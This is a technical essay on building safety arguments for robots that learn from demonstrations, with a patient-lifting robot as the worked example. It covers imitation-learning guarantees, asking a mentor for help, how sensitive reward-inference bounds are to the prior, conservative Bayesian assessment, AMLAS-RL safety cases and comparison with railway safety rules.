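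This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out quickly by themselves, and with a smooth, predictable demonstrator. The proof uses two stable systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's actions would destabilise the other system, and the learner has too few recordings to determine which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. Any simple policy that imitates the demonstrator well destabilises one of the two systems.

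Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a difficult system of this kind. Ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Taking random actions or no action was worse than using the learned policies at first but better in the end, because the system settled by itself. Two techniques already popular in robotics reduced the errors. Diffusion policies generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Adding action chunking, in which the robot carries out four or eight actions before looking at the state again, reduced the errors further. The drawback of chunking for a patient is that the robot can't respond to a cry of pain until the chunk ends.

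The exponential growth also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner doesn't know the dynamics and has no further contact with the environment. This is a worst case for a system built to be hard, so it doesn't predict how a lifting robot will behave, but it does show that a low error on held-out recordings is weak evidence about a long task. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that errors compound only to a limited degree under ordinary cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states. For the lifting robot, this suggests recording lifts of a weighted dummy that start with the sling tilted slightly in various directions.

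### Bounding the probability of an event

A guarantee could limit the probability of the catastrophe itself, without using returns. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does this for an imitator that learns while it works, without resets. The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. Suppose three models give "lift now" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and give "wait" the rest. The imitator lifts with probability 0.1, waits with probability 0.1, and asks the nurse with probability 0.8. In an unfamiliar situation, models that agreed on every earlier lift may disagree, and the robot then asks for help.

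Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout, its probability under the imitator is also bounded. The guarantee requires no reward function and no limit on how bad the event can be, so it is much closer to a safety claim than a performance gap is.

The limit is weak, though. It shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's rarity, so making the event a million times rarer for the demonstrator barely changes it. In an easy case with 100 steps, two actions and half of the prior weight on the correct model of the demonstrator, suppose $\alpha$, which here decides how much posterior weight a model needs to count as leading, is 0.05. The limit then falls below 1 only for events with a probability of less than about $10^{-920}$ under the demonstrator. The limit also doesn't cover runs in which the correct model drops out of the leading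 set, which can happen with a probability of up to 10% in this example. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces that 10% but weakens the limit further.

In a simulation, the method did far better than its theoretical guarantee. An imitator made restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average. A client needed a recommendation in only 37.5% of steps, so these requests amount to about 4% of the actual decisions. No client quit in any of 20 runs, but that result is still compatible with a true quitting rate of nearly 5% per client.

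All of this assumes that one of the models is exactly right about the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. If no model in the set accounts for drains, the models' predictions will agree even when a drain has snagged, and the robot won't ask.

### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the models of the demonstrator with a measure of similarity. In each round the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action for the current situation. The learner's score for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Multiplying the scores gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, so one score near zero brings the product near zero even if the average is high.

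Their first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small groups that the learner never asks about most of them, and an answer about one group doesn't help with any other. Without further assumptions, the learner has to keep asking at a steady rate.

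Two assumptions make the guarantee possible. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. And if the learner uses the mentor's action from a similar situation, the added risk must be at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm follows its best estimate of the mentor's policy, but queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. It also occasionally queries the mentor at random to improve its estimate.

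Both the rate of questions and the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, questions grow roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ and the extra risk falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. For a million lifts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions to the mentor | Extra risk of catastrophe over all the lifts |
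|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 370,000 | 14% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% |

The first row gives a strong guarantee, since an extra risk of 1% over a million lifts is one extra catastrophe per hundred million lifts. But it requires describing the patient, sling and bed with a single number, which nobody can do. With ten numbers, the nurse answers questions on 72% of lifts and the guarantee is still weak. These figures are upper limits, and a real system might need far fewer questions, but the evidence for its safety would then have to come from tests rather than the guarantee.

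The similarity assumption is also hard to verify. Two patients can look identical to the robot's sensors even though one has a broken hip. The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application. The mentor must also answer before the robot acts, which is feasible beside a bed but much harder in a car at motorway speed.

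The guarantee also compares the learner with the mentor on the same sequence of situations. If an early action leads the learner into more dangerous situations than the mentor would have met, that doesn't count against the learner. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which some actions can't be undone. Both the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero, although the total may keep growing.

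### Choosing which situations to demonstrate

Asking before deployment is easier, because Brown and colleagues' robot can ask about the state with the highest bound without entering it first. The worst-case result of Rajaraman and colleagues doesn't apply directly, since their learner can ask only about the state it is in. In a simulated highway task with human demonstrations entered by keyboard, the robot's questions moved towards less common states and corner cases as the number of initial demonstrations grew. An assessor would want this, but the robot can ask only about states in its model, so it will never ask about a snagged drain if the model has no drains.

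When people know about a hazard, they can stage it. A nurse can demonstrate on a dummy how to handle a snagged drain in a few minutes, whereas recording one that happened by chance would take thousands of lifts. The softmax likelihood can use staged recordings without adjustment because it is calculated for each choice given the state in which the nurse made it. Feature matching would need an adjustment because the staged lifts would distort the nurses' average totals.

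### Restricting operation to familiar situations

The last option is to keep the robot out of situations where nobody has checked its competence. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) develops this idea for robot arms that act on camera images. The method generates many positions near the demonstrated ones and keeps those where the camera can see the target and the view is familiar to the policy's vision system. If the arm is about to leave the region formed by these positions, a recovery controller changes the policy's command as little as possible to keep the arm inside.

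Two policies were tested on a real robot arm that sorts sweets into a bin. The arm succeeded in 42–70% of runs without the controller, depending on the policy, clutter and disturbances, and in 79–87% with it. The method needs neither retraining nor a model of the dynamics.

However, the "execution guarantee" that Ahmed and colleagues define guarantees the policy's best attainable success rate. A policy that at best succeeds 85% of the time can satisfy it and still fail in 15% of runs, and the definition does not limit the harm done in those runs. A familiar view may also hide a danger if the snagged part of the drain is under the blanket.

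Restricting operation reduces availability. Ahmed and colleagues note that their recovery controller can be overly conservative in constrained environments. Suppose the lifting robot has a monitor that hands unfamiliar lifts back to the nurses and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones. With 20,000 lifts a year, that is about 400 unnecessary handovers, while a drain snags in only two lifts. If the monitor detects 90% of snagged drains, an undetected snag still occurs in one of every 100,000 lifts. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, the hospital has to stage 29 snags and the monitor has to detect all of them.

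## Finding out how much of the bound comes from the prior

A value-at-risk bound depends on the prior as well as on the demonstrations. If no recorded choice involves a hazard, the hazard's weight keeps its prior distribution, and the bound may depend on a number someone chose before recording any demonstrations. An assessor therefore needs to know how much the bound would change under a different, equally reasonable prior.

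### Why demonstrations cannot settle the reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case of a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. Recording more lifts doesn't solve the problem, because no number of demonstrations can distinguish reward functions that lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

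Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose $\Phi(s)$ is any number assigned to each state, and $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ is added to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the performance gap stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the converse to economics, where Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity left if the analyst knows the dynamics and the probability of every choice in every state. In that ideal case, the demonstrations would determine the gap, and the prior would not matter.

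Real recordings are further from the ideal because they cover only situations the expert reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the reward can also change freely in situations the expert never reaches, and a learned policy may well reach them. Even when experts meet a hazard and consistently avoid it, their behavior reveals little about how severe the harm would be.

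Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and left the effects of other priors to future work. Brown and colleagues used a uniform prior again two years later, but noted that the prior could instead include an analyst's knowledge of the task or the demonstrator.

### Two priors, two bounds

Suppose the learned policy is optimal except that, once per lift, it needlessly swings the patient's arm across an infusion line. This lowers the return by 0.1 if tugging the line is a mild harm and by 0.9 if it is a severe one. None of the recorded patients had an infusion line, so the demonstrations are equally likely whether the harm is mild or severe, and the posterior probability that it is severe equals the prior.

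With a 4% prior on "severe", 96% of the posterior weight lies on a gap of 0.1, and the 95% value-at-risk is 0.1. With a 6% prior, only 94% of the weight lies there, and the value-at-risk is 0.9. Two engineers with no data on the hazard, whose priors differ by two percentage points, would therefore report bounds that differ by a factor of nine.

Conditional value-at-risk instead averages the gap over the worst 5% of the posterior. With the 4% prior, the gap is 0.9 in four-fifths of that tail and 0.1 in the rest, so the average is 0.74.

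| Prior on "severe" | 95% value-at-risk | 95% conditional value-at-risk | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 4% | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 6% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The conditional figure rises steadily, so a reviewer gets some warning even at 1%. It also depends on the size of the loss. If the severe loss were 9 instead of 0.9, the conditional figure under the 4% prior would rise to 7.2, while the value-at-risk would stay at 0.1. But both figures come from the prior, so replacing one with the other adds no evidence about infusion lines.

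When the share of posterior weight on gaps above the margin $\epsilon$ is close to 5%, the reported bound also depends on the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, Brown and Niekum's formula selects the 961st smallest gap, which under the 4% prior is 0.9 in about half of all runs. With 10,000 samples, the bound is almost always 0.1. A developer should therefore report this share along with the bound.

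A uniform prior doesn't avoid the choice between 4% and 6%. If the absolute weights of $k$ features sum to 1 and the prior is uniform, a given feature has probability $2^{-k}$ of being a penalty with more than half of the total weight. That is 6.25% with four features and 3.1% with five. If "severe" means that tugging the line has more than half of the weight, a developer who adds a fifth feature, such as motor noise, moves the prior probability of "severe" from above 5% to below it without expressing any view about infusion lines. In Brown and Niekum's driving test, which had six features, the prior probability that collisions were the dominant penalty was 1.6%. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that accuracy is sensitive to which features the analyst selects, and cites a proof that accuracy is closely tied to how those features are scaled.

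### Testing the bound against other priors

An assessor can ask the developer to do four things:

1. List the features that the demonstrations do not inform. To find them, change one weight at a time, hold the others fixed, and recalculate the likelihood. If it hardly moves over some range, the demonstrations do not inform the weight within that range.
2. For each of these features, write down the range of priors that someone could defend, with the reasons.
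3. Recalculate the bound over those ranges and report the lowest and highest results.
4. Find the smallest change in the prior that pushes the bound above the margin $\epsilon$.

The third step usually takes little computation, because the developer can reuse the existing samples by multiplying each sample's weight by the ratio of its new prior probability to its old one. Raising the prior probability of "severe" from 4% to 6% multiplies the weights of the severe samples by 1.5 and those of the mild samples by 0.98. If the original run produced hardly any severe samples, the developer has to run the sampler again.

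For a hazard with two levels of severity, the fourth step has a simple answer. Let $B$ be the probability of the demonstrations if the hazard is mild, divided by their probability if it is severe. If only the severe loss exceeds the margin, the claim fails once the prior probability of "severe" exceeds $p^*$, where

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,B.$$

For the infusion line, $B=1$ and $p^*$ is 5%, so a developer who assumed 4% has a margin of one percentage point. The claim would hold for any prior up to 34% if the demonstrations favoured "mild" by 10 to 1, but only up to 0.5% if they favoured "severe" by the same ratio.

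The developer should vary the priors together. Suppose there are ten such hazards, each independently severe with probability 0.3%, and a single severe one breaks the claim. The chance that at least one is severe is about 3%, which is low enough for the claim to hold. If only one prior changed, it would have to rise eightfold, to 2.4%, before the claim failed. If all ten rose together, the claim would fail at 0.51% each, and few people could justify choosing 0.3% over 0.51%.

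When the margin is this thin, recording more lifts of the same kind won't widen it, but a different kind of demonstration might. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an analyst can recover the reward up to a constant from an expert who pursues it in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. That would be enough here, because a constant doesn't affect the gap. The proof assumes that the expert randomises in a way similar to the softmax.

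A hospital can apply the idea on a small scale by attaching an infusion line to a dummy and arranging the bed so that a nurse who goes round the line incurs a penalty of 0.5 for time and effort. If tugging the line is severe, going round is better by 0.4; if it is mild, going straight across is better by 0.4. With $\beta=10$, a single choice shifts the odds by a factor of about 55. Starting from the 6% prior, the probability of "severe" falls to 0.1% if the nurse goes straight across and rises to 78% if she goes round. Both results are far from the 5% threshold, provided that she treats the dummy as she would a patient.

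### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Reliability assessors face a similar problem with failure rates. If a system has rarely or never failed in testing, the result of a Bayesian calculation depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who has to specify a full prior distribution will include assumptions that nobody can justify. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then finds the prior least favourable to the claim among all those consistent with these beliefs.

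Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their main example is the claim that a vehicle's fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States in 2013, which was $p=1.09\times10^{-8}$ per mile. The assessor states two beliefs. The first is that the vehicle has probability $\theta$ of meeting its engineering goal $g$, a rate 100 times lower than $p$. The second is that no vehicle can have a rate below $10^{-15}$, because a tyre can always burst.

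The worst prior consistent with these beliefs has only two points. It puts probability $\theta$ exactly on the goal, and the rest just above the human rate. These are the two places where miles without a fatality do least to separate a good vehicle from a bad one. After $n$ such miles, the assessor has 95% confidence in the claim if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p-g}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

With $\theta=90\%$, Zhao and colleagues obtain 69 million miles, and with $\theta=10\%$, 476 million. The classical calculation in a well-known study by the RAND Corporation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. The formula gives the other values in this table:

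| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets its goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The result therefore still depends on the prior. An assessor who is 95% confident at the outset needs no road testing. But the result now depends on the prior only through this one number, and a regulator can ask what supports it. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the stated beliefs give no reason to trust such a claim. Fatalities sharply increase the number of miles required. With one fatality and $\theta=90\%$, a claim of $4.12\times10^{-9}$ needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

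A prior that is the worst case for one quantity may be optimistic for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it leads to unjustified optimism. For the infusion line, suppose the assessor can defend only that severe harm has a probability of at most 4% and a loss of at most 9. Every such prior gives a value-at-risk of at most 0.1, so one with a severe loss of 0.9 is a worst case for value-at-risk. Its conditional value-at-risk is 0.74, but the highest among these priors is 7.2.

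In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) distinguish this conservatism from robustness. A robust analysis reports the range of results over all admissible priors, as in the third step of the procedure above. A narrow range means that the result depends little on which of those priors is used. A conservative analysis checks only whether the worst result is acceptable. The worst result is enough to decide whether to approve a robot, but the range is more useful for deciding which hazard to investigate next.

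The method also works for a performance bound. If the assessor can defend only that the infusion-line hazard is severe with probability at most 10%, the worst prior gives a bound of 0.9. To claim a bound of 0.1, the assessor would have to defend a probability of 5% or less. However, a reward function has many weights, and if the assessor states no beliefs about them, the worst prior puts all its probability on the single reward function under which the robot does worst. The demonstrations couldn't exclude that reward function, because the softmax never gives one a likelihood of exactly zero. The resulting bound would be at least as loose as the feature-count bound, which needs no prior. A workable compromise is to keep an ordinary prior for the features that the demonstrations inform well and use the worst-case prior only for the listed hazards.

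The record of failures also needs enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and that fails once after a long failure-free period. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of failure occurred can regain 95% confidence by watching more correct decisions. An assessor who knows it was a false alarm, but has justified only a lower limit on the total failure rate, can never regain it. Under the worst prior, a good monitor's rare failures are all misses, so it could not have raised the false alarm. The assessor with the vaguer log thus reaches the more favourable verdict, which is why Salako and Muhammad describe attempts to use such vague data conservatively as naive. The assessor who knows it was a false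 alarm can regain confidence if there is evidence for a separate lower limit on the rate of each kind of failure.

### Can a prior carry a safety claim?

Defenders of priors say that engineering approval rests on judgement anyway, and that writing the judgement down exposes it to criticism. Someone has to be fairly confident in a vehicle before letting it onto public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on how often similar systems that passed similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. Experts can also supply such numbers through established elicitation methods. Salako and Muhammad cite the NUREG-1150 nuclear risk assessments, which used formal expert elicitation for quantities with too little data. They say these protocols are meant to make judgements transparent, reproducible and less prone to bias, and they don't claim that a true prior exists for the experts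 to discover.

The objection is that a premise nobody can test shouldn't decide whether a robot lifts patients. This applies less to a prior on a vehicle's failure rate, because people can estimate the rate as the miles accumulate, and a fatality is strong evidence against the claim that the vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver. It applies more to a prior on the weight of an unrecorded hazard in the nurses' reward function, because the robot could work for years without anyone learning whether 4% was a better prior than 6%. Even an injury would show that the hazard exists, but not how the nurses would have weighed it.

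For such weights, the objection seems right. But the hospital doesn't need to infer from demonstrations how bad it is to pull out an infusion line. It can use clinicians' judgment and injury records to set that weight as a requirement. How often a line is in the way and how often the robot catches it remain uncertain, but later evidence can contradict an estimate of either frequency. A prior on a frequency can reasonably support a safety claim if the claim holds across the whole defensible range. The developer should also record the prior, the evidence and the names of the people who chose it before calculating any bound, so that nobody can later change the prior to turn 6% into 4%.

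### Priors from vision-language models

Recent work takes the prior from a model trained on text and images from the internet instead of from experts. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) use such a model to estimate how risky it is for a robot arm to bring one object close to another, such as a cup of water to a laptop. They had ChatGPT rate about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe) and used the ratings as the prior probability that a pair is safe. The likelihood comes from seven short videos of a person moving objects safely around others, which show how much distance the person keeps. They multiply the prior by the likelihood to get a score for each pair at each distance.

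The method is attractive because it can cover 60,000 combinations, more than any demonstrator could act out. Early results are also encouraging. In each of two scenes with five possible paths for a cup, the method picked the same safest and riskiest paths as a panel of 17 people. Random choice would match the panel in both scenes once in 400 attempts. In 16 experiments with a robot arm, 14 raters gave the method's paths the top rating for low risk 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 times for paths that a person steered by remote control.

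These tests measure agreement with people's impressions of risk, not actual harm. Chen and colleagues caution that the prior is "not necessarily human-aligned" and rely on the videos to correct it for the objects at hand. The videos can't correct it for a hazard missing from the demonstrations. They use their score only to compare risks, because turning it into a probability would require data on unsafe behaviour, which they deliberately avoid collecting. Distinguishing a 4% bound from a 6% bound also requires much finer information than a five-point rating provides.

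The system's object categories may also not cover the setting where it is deployed. It matches everything it sees to the nearest of 338 categories that ChatGPT listed for kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, so on a hospital ward it could classify an infusion line as a garden hose.

To validate such a prior for a safety claim, a developer would have to compare it with outcomes. If the model assigns a 4% probability of "severe" to each of a large group of hazards, about 4% of them should prove severe in the hospital's incident records. Distinguishing 4% from 6% takes roughly 700 such hazards, for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The incidents should also be unlikely to appear in the model's training data. The developer should repeat the queries with different wording and with other models, use the spread of answers as the range in the sensitivity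 analysis, and redo the work whenever the model changes. A model that hasn't passed such a test can still suggest hazards for the assessor's list, where a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

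## Placing the bound in a safety case: a patient-lifting robot

A hospital approving a lifting robot needs a complete argument for its safety, and a performance bound can be only part of it. Safety engineers set out this argument in a safety case. The case has a top-level claim, for example that the robot drops at most one patient per 100,000 lifts on this hospital's orthopaedic wards. The engineers explain why narrower claims, such as "the brakes hold the load if the power fails", together establish the top-level one. They support the lowest-level claims with evidence such as test reports and accident records.

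A defeater is a reason why part of the case might fail. Suppose the developer claims that the robot keeps the sling level and offers a thousand test lifts as evidence. An incident report of a tilted sling would contradict the claim itself (a rebutting defeater). A miscalibrated tilt sensor would discredit the evidence (an undermining defeater). If all thousand lifts used dummies of the same weight, the evidence could be sound and the claim still false for heavier patients (an undercutting defeater).

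Performance bounds are mostly open to undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that a bound supports the safety claim even if the mathematics is right. For example, a small gap in return between the robot and its demonstrator may be weak evidence about how often the robot drops patients. The developer should record each defeater next to the step it threatens, then either answer it with evidence or leave it open for the hospital to accept or refuse.

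### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. It was designed for supervised learning, so it suits a robot that copies the nurses' recorded actions. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to policies that learn by acting, usually in a simulator. Their version, AMLAS-RL, is a better fit for a robot that infers a reward function and then trains on it. Each of its six stages ends with an argument built from a template and the evidence for that argument. For the lifting robot, the stages and the possible role of a demonstrator-relative bound would be:

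1. Safety scoping. The developer describes the robot, the ward and the learned component, and decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. The limit of one drop per 100,000 lifts enters here. AMLAS assumes that these requirements are correct, and the overall safety case has to justify them. A bound can't help, because it contains no information about which drop rate is tolerable.
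2. Safety requirements. Engineers translate the requirements into a form they can build and test against. Imrie and colleagues expect little translation when the policy controls the whole system, because the danger lies in sequences of actions and not in single ones. "A performance gap of at most 0.05" could be a requirement only if someone has shown that such a gap keeps drops within the limit.
3. Data management. The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The stopping rule of Trinh and colleagues could support a claim that the demonstrations are informative enough about the reward, but not a claim that they include every dangerous situation. The developer also writes a training plan and an internal test plan, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developer doesn't see.
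4. Model learning. The developer trains one or more policies, logs the design choices (including the reward function) and picks the best candidate with the internal tests. The bound is most useful here, because it can reject a poor policy before anyone builds a test rig.
5. Model verification. The independent team tests the chosen policy, especially in situations likely to be dangerous, and analyses a formal model of it where possible. Imrie and colleagues stress that this evaluation has to go beyond the reward function. A bound on return can therefore only supplement it.
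6. Model deployment. The team integrates the policy into the real robot, runs it through realistic scenarios and logs sequences of behaviour that end in errors. A bound calculated in a model of the ward is not evidence about the integrated robot.

The order matters because the requirements should exist before training starts. A developer who already has a finished robot and a bound can follow only part of the method. Imrie and colleagues cite a small test car's safety case, which applied three AMLAS stages to an existing component.

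Imrie and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In 500 random missions, the trained vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements, with 60.8% success, an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and 5.4% collisions. The verification team then ran 250 missions that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle failed two requirements in this situation and recommended going back to stage 3.

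Targeted tests help here because an average over all missions can hide problems with a rare starting position, just as it can hide a snagged drain.

The figures don't fully support the verdicts, though. With 500 missions, an observed success rate of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 65%, so it doesn't establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. A rate of 57.6% over 250 missions doesn't clearly show that it fails the requirement, either. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average, and a vehicle that averages 15.5 steps could exceed 20 on many missions. The printed formal version of the requirements also swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so it requires a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a notation error, but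 an assessor should check for such errors at stage 2.

### Comparison with a reference system

The argument that a robot is acceptable because it performs about as well as the nurses resembles one allowed in EU railway law. Under Regulation 402/2013, the Common Safety Method for railways, a company can show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. If a suitable reference system covers the hazard, the company may treat the risk as acceptable and derive its safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or accident record. An independent body assesses how the company applied the method.

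French railway engineers use a related principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which requires the overall risk of a new system to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing one. "Globally" means that a lower risk from one hazard can offset a higher risk from another, as features can offset each other in a return. But the railway comparison counts only harm, so faster service can't compensate for injuries, whereas in the robot's return a faster lift can compensate for dropping a patient.

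A reference system has to meet four conditions under the EU method. Nurses don't meet all of them easily:

| Condition | Nurses as the reference |
|---|---|
| Use has shown its safety level to be acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today | Met only if the hospital knows the drop rate of the nurses who gave the demonstrations and would accept that rate in a new system |
| Similar functions and interfaces | The function is the same, but a nurse can feel a patient tense up and understands "stop, my hip" |
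| Similar operational conditions | Met only if the robot lifts the same kinds of patient, with the same help available and the same freedom to postpone a lift |
| Similar environmental conditions | Usually met if the demonstrations come from the wards where the robot will work |

The first condition is the most important. A hospital may tolerate the nurses' drop rate because it has had no alternative, but still refuse to buy a machine with the same rate.

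Where the new system differs from the reference, the company has to show that it is still at least as safe, or add safety measures. A lifting robot differs in ways that no nurse's record covers. Its power can fail with a patient in the air, and its sensors can drift. A software fault can also repeat a mistake, such as misreading a strap, in every robot that meets the same conditions, while a nurse who misreads a strap makes the mistake once. The powered hoist that the hospital already uses would be a better reference for the motors, brakes and sling.

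If comparison fails, the company has to estimate the risk explicitly. The railway method then requires results accurate enough that minor changes in the assumptions don't lead to significantly different requirements. The value-at-risk bound for the infusion line would probably not meet this condition, because it rose ninefold when the prior moved from 4% to 6%.

### Matching the nurses misses the target

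Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital wants at most one dropped patient per 100,000 lifts, and its records show that the nurses drop one in 2,000. The robot's return equals the nurses'. That doesn't guarantee an equal drop rate, but even if the drop rates are equal too, the robot drops 50 patients per 100,000 lifts, which is 50 times the target. In a hospital with 20,000 lifts a year, that means ten drops a year, when the target allows one every five years.

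Tightening the bound relative to the nurses isn't enough to meet the target, because even a certified excess of zero would only limit the robot's drop rate to the nurses' own 50 per 100,000. The developer would have to show that the robot drops patients 98% less often than the nurses do.

A bound against the best possible return could do it in principle. Suppose the best policy never drops anyone, drops carry half of the reward weight, and nothing else in the reward can offset a drop. Without discounting, the gap would then have to be at most 0.000005, one ten-thousandth of the 0.05 in the earlier examples. The model of lifting would have to be comparably precise.

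The target isn't especially strict. At 12 lifts per operating hour, it allows one drop every 8,300 hours. Under the railway method, if a technical failure can directly cause an accident that kills a few people, the company needn't reduce the risk further if the failure occurs no more than once in 10 million operating hours. Even if only one drop in a hundred is fatal, the lifting target allows deaths 12 times as often as the railway method allows such failures.

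Testing the robot directly would take about 300,000 lifts without a drop, or 15 years of lifting at one hospital, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. If one patient falls, the required number rises to about 474,000 lifts. A good robot can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate is one drop per million lifts, it has a 26% chance of at least one drop in 300,000.

Rejecting a bad robot is much quicker than certifying a good one. A robot that drops patients as often as the nurses do has a 99% chance of at least one drop in 10,000 lifts, and the hospital can stop testing long before then. Most of the test lifts should use dummies. Ten test rigs that each lift a dummy every five minutes, day and night, would finish 300,000 lifts in about three and a half months. They would provide good evidence about straps, brakes and motors, but not about how the robot handles patients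 who faint or grab the bed rail.

### An argument that could stand

A better safety case uses the bound only for what it measures and supports each claim about harm with separate evidence. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) already separates the task from the safety checks in a similar way. Its robot learns household tasks, such as loading an oven, from a single video of a person. The robot tries movements close to the person's, but before it moves, separate neural networks estimate how likely each movement is to cause a collision, excessive force, a lost grip or another failure. The robot chooses the movements with the lowest estimated risk, and if none seems safe, it backs up and tries something else.

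With this arrangement, the person in the video doesn't have to demonstrate every danger. But the networks learned from simulation, so their estimates need separate evidence. In a lifting robot, load sensors, mechanical brakes and fixed limits can do much of the checking, and engineers know how to test those better than they know how to test networks.

For the lifting robot, the argument can use the fact that a drop takes two failures. First the robot gets into a dangerous state, such as lifting with a strap half off its hook. Then the protective functions fail to prevent the fall. If $d$ is the share of lifts with a dangerous state and $m$ is the share of those states that the protective functions miss, the drop rate is

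$$A^L=d\,m.$$

Suppose staff supervise 10,000 lifts and log five dangerous states. With 95% confidence, $d$ is at most one in 951, so $m$ must be at most 0.95% to meet the target. The hospital can show this, also with 95% confidence, if it stages 314 dangerous states with dummies instead of patients and the protective functions catch every one. Both limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence. The hospital needs about 10,300 lifts instead of 300,000.

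This saving depends on the staged states resembling real ones. Suppose the camera that guides the robot also feeds the monitor, and 5% of dangerous states arise because a blanket covers that camera. The monitor misses at least those 5%. At the observed rate of one dangerous state per 2,000 lifts, this alone causes one drop per 40,000 lifts, which is 2.5 times the target. The monitor could still pass all 314 staged tests if none of them covers the camera.

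The protective functions also have to be designed for lifting a person. A force limit low enough to make any contact harmless would stop the robot from lifting, because an 80 kg patient puts nearly 800 newtons on the straps. The robot needs one limit for the total load, another for the difference between straps, and a much lower one for an arm that presses on the patient's body. A protective stop, which halts the machine when a sensor detects danger, is safe for a robot beside a conveyor belt but can leave a lifted patient hanging in a bad position, so the robot also has to be able to lower the patient without power.

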